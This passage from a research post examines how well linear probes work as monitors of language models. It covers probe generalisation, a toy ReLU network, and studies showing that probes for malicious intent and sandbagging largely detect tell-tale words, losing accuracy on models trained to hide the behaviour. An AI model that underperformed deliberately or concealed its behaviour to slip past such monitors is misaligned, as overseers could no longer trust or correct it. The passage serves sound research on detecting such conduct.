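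Linear probes usually still work after the data changes, although this argument implies that almost any change should make them fail. The most common reply in the discussion of Marks's post was that basic features vary more strongly than their combinations. If the third coordinate is s times as large as the first, the widest-margin probe computes a + s²x. Its score on the new data is a(1 − s²), which has the right sign for any s below 1. With s = 0.5, the score shrinks from 1.25 in training to 0.75, so the probe still works but has less protection against noise.

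The combinations may also be less readable than Marks's results suggest. In one participant's similar experiment with the sentiment of product reviews, probes exceeded 90% accuracy on each feature alone but reached at most 75% on their exclusive-or. A probe can score 75% just by detecting whether at least one feature is present.

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) studies a toy network with one layer of ReLU units that learned to compute "and" for every pair of 100 inputs, three of which were active at a time. For any two inputs, the units fall into four groups, according to whether their weight on each input is positive or negative. A weighted sum of the four group averages can give either input or their exclusive-or. The weights in this sum have sizes of about 4, 4, 2.7 and 2.7 for a single input, and about 6.7, 6.7, 13.3 and 0 for the exclusive-or. A penalty on large weights therefore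 favours reading a single input over reading the exclusive-or.

A penalised probe may not learn either of these solutions, but judging by the toy network's numbers, it would still generalise. If we use the four group averages as coordinates and ignore interference from other inputs, the smallest weights that separate the concept's two values by one unit when the second input is absent are 4, 4, −2 and −2. Apart from a constant, these weights give scores of 0 without the concept and 1 with it when the second input is absent, and 0.1 and 0.8 when it is present. A threshold of 0.5 therefore works in both cases.

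Newgas notes that the preference may reverse for some networks if the penalty is on the sum of the weights' absolute values instead of the sum of their squares. He also thinks such regular weights are unlikely outside toy models.

### Words that give the answer away

The easiest signal for a probe on a language model to pick up is often the text itself. For example, a probe meant to detect malicious requests may instead detect the words they usually contain. *The Illusion of Intent* (2026) tested this by removing highly predictive words from prompts. Across several language models, the AUROC of linear probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10.

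A probe with an AUROC below 0.10 ranks harmless prompts above malicious ones more than 90% of the time, so reversing its sign would give an AUROC above 0.90. The paper describes this result as a collapse, but the altered prompts must still have differed in ways the probe could detect, only in the opposite direction. This is strong evidence that the probe had not learned a stable direction for intent, though it is not evidence that the model fails to represent intent.

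*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) studied probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. A system prompt telling the model to underperform, or the model's written plan to do so, gives a probe direct evidence of sandbagging. Researchers routinely filter out such text when they test monitors that read only a model's output. Filtering it out for the probes lowered their AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

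They also trained models to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. The table compares results for these models with results from the usual evaluation, which leaves in the text that mentions the behaviour.

| Behaviour | AUROC with the text left in | AUROC on models that never verbalise it |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |

For sandbagging, the probe has almost no ability left to detect the behaviour. Someone who saw only the 0.89 could easily have concluded that the probe detected an intention to underperform. But the second comparison changes the model as well as the text. A model trained to behave this way silently may represent the behaviour along a different direction, or hardly represent it at all. Training a new probe on the silent models' hidden vectors would help separate these possibilities, as refitting did for the deception probes that transferred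 badly.
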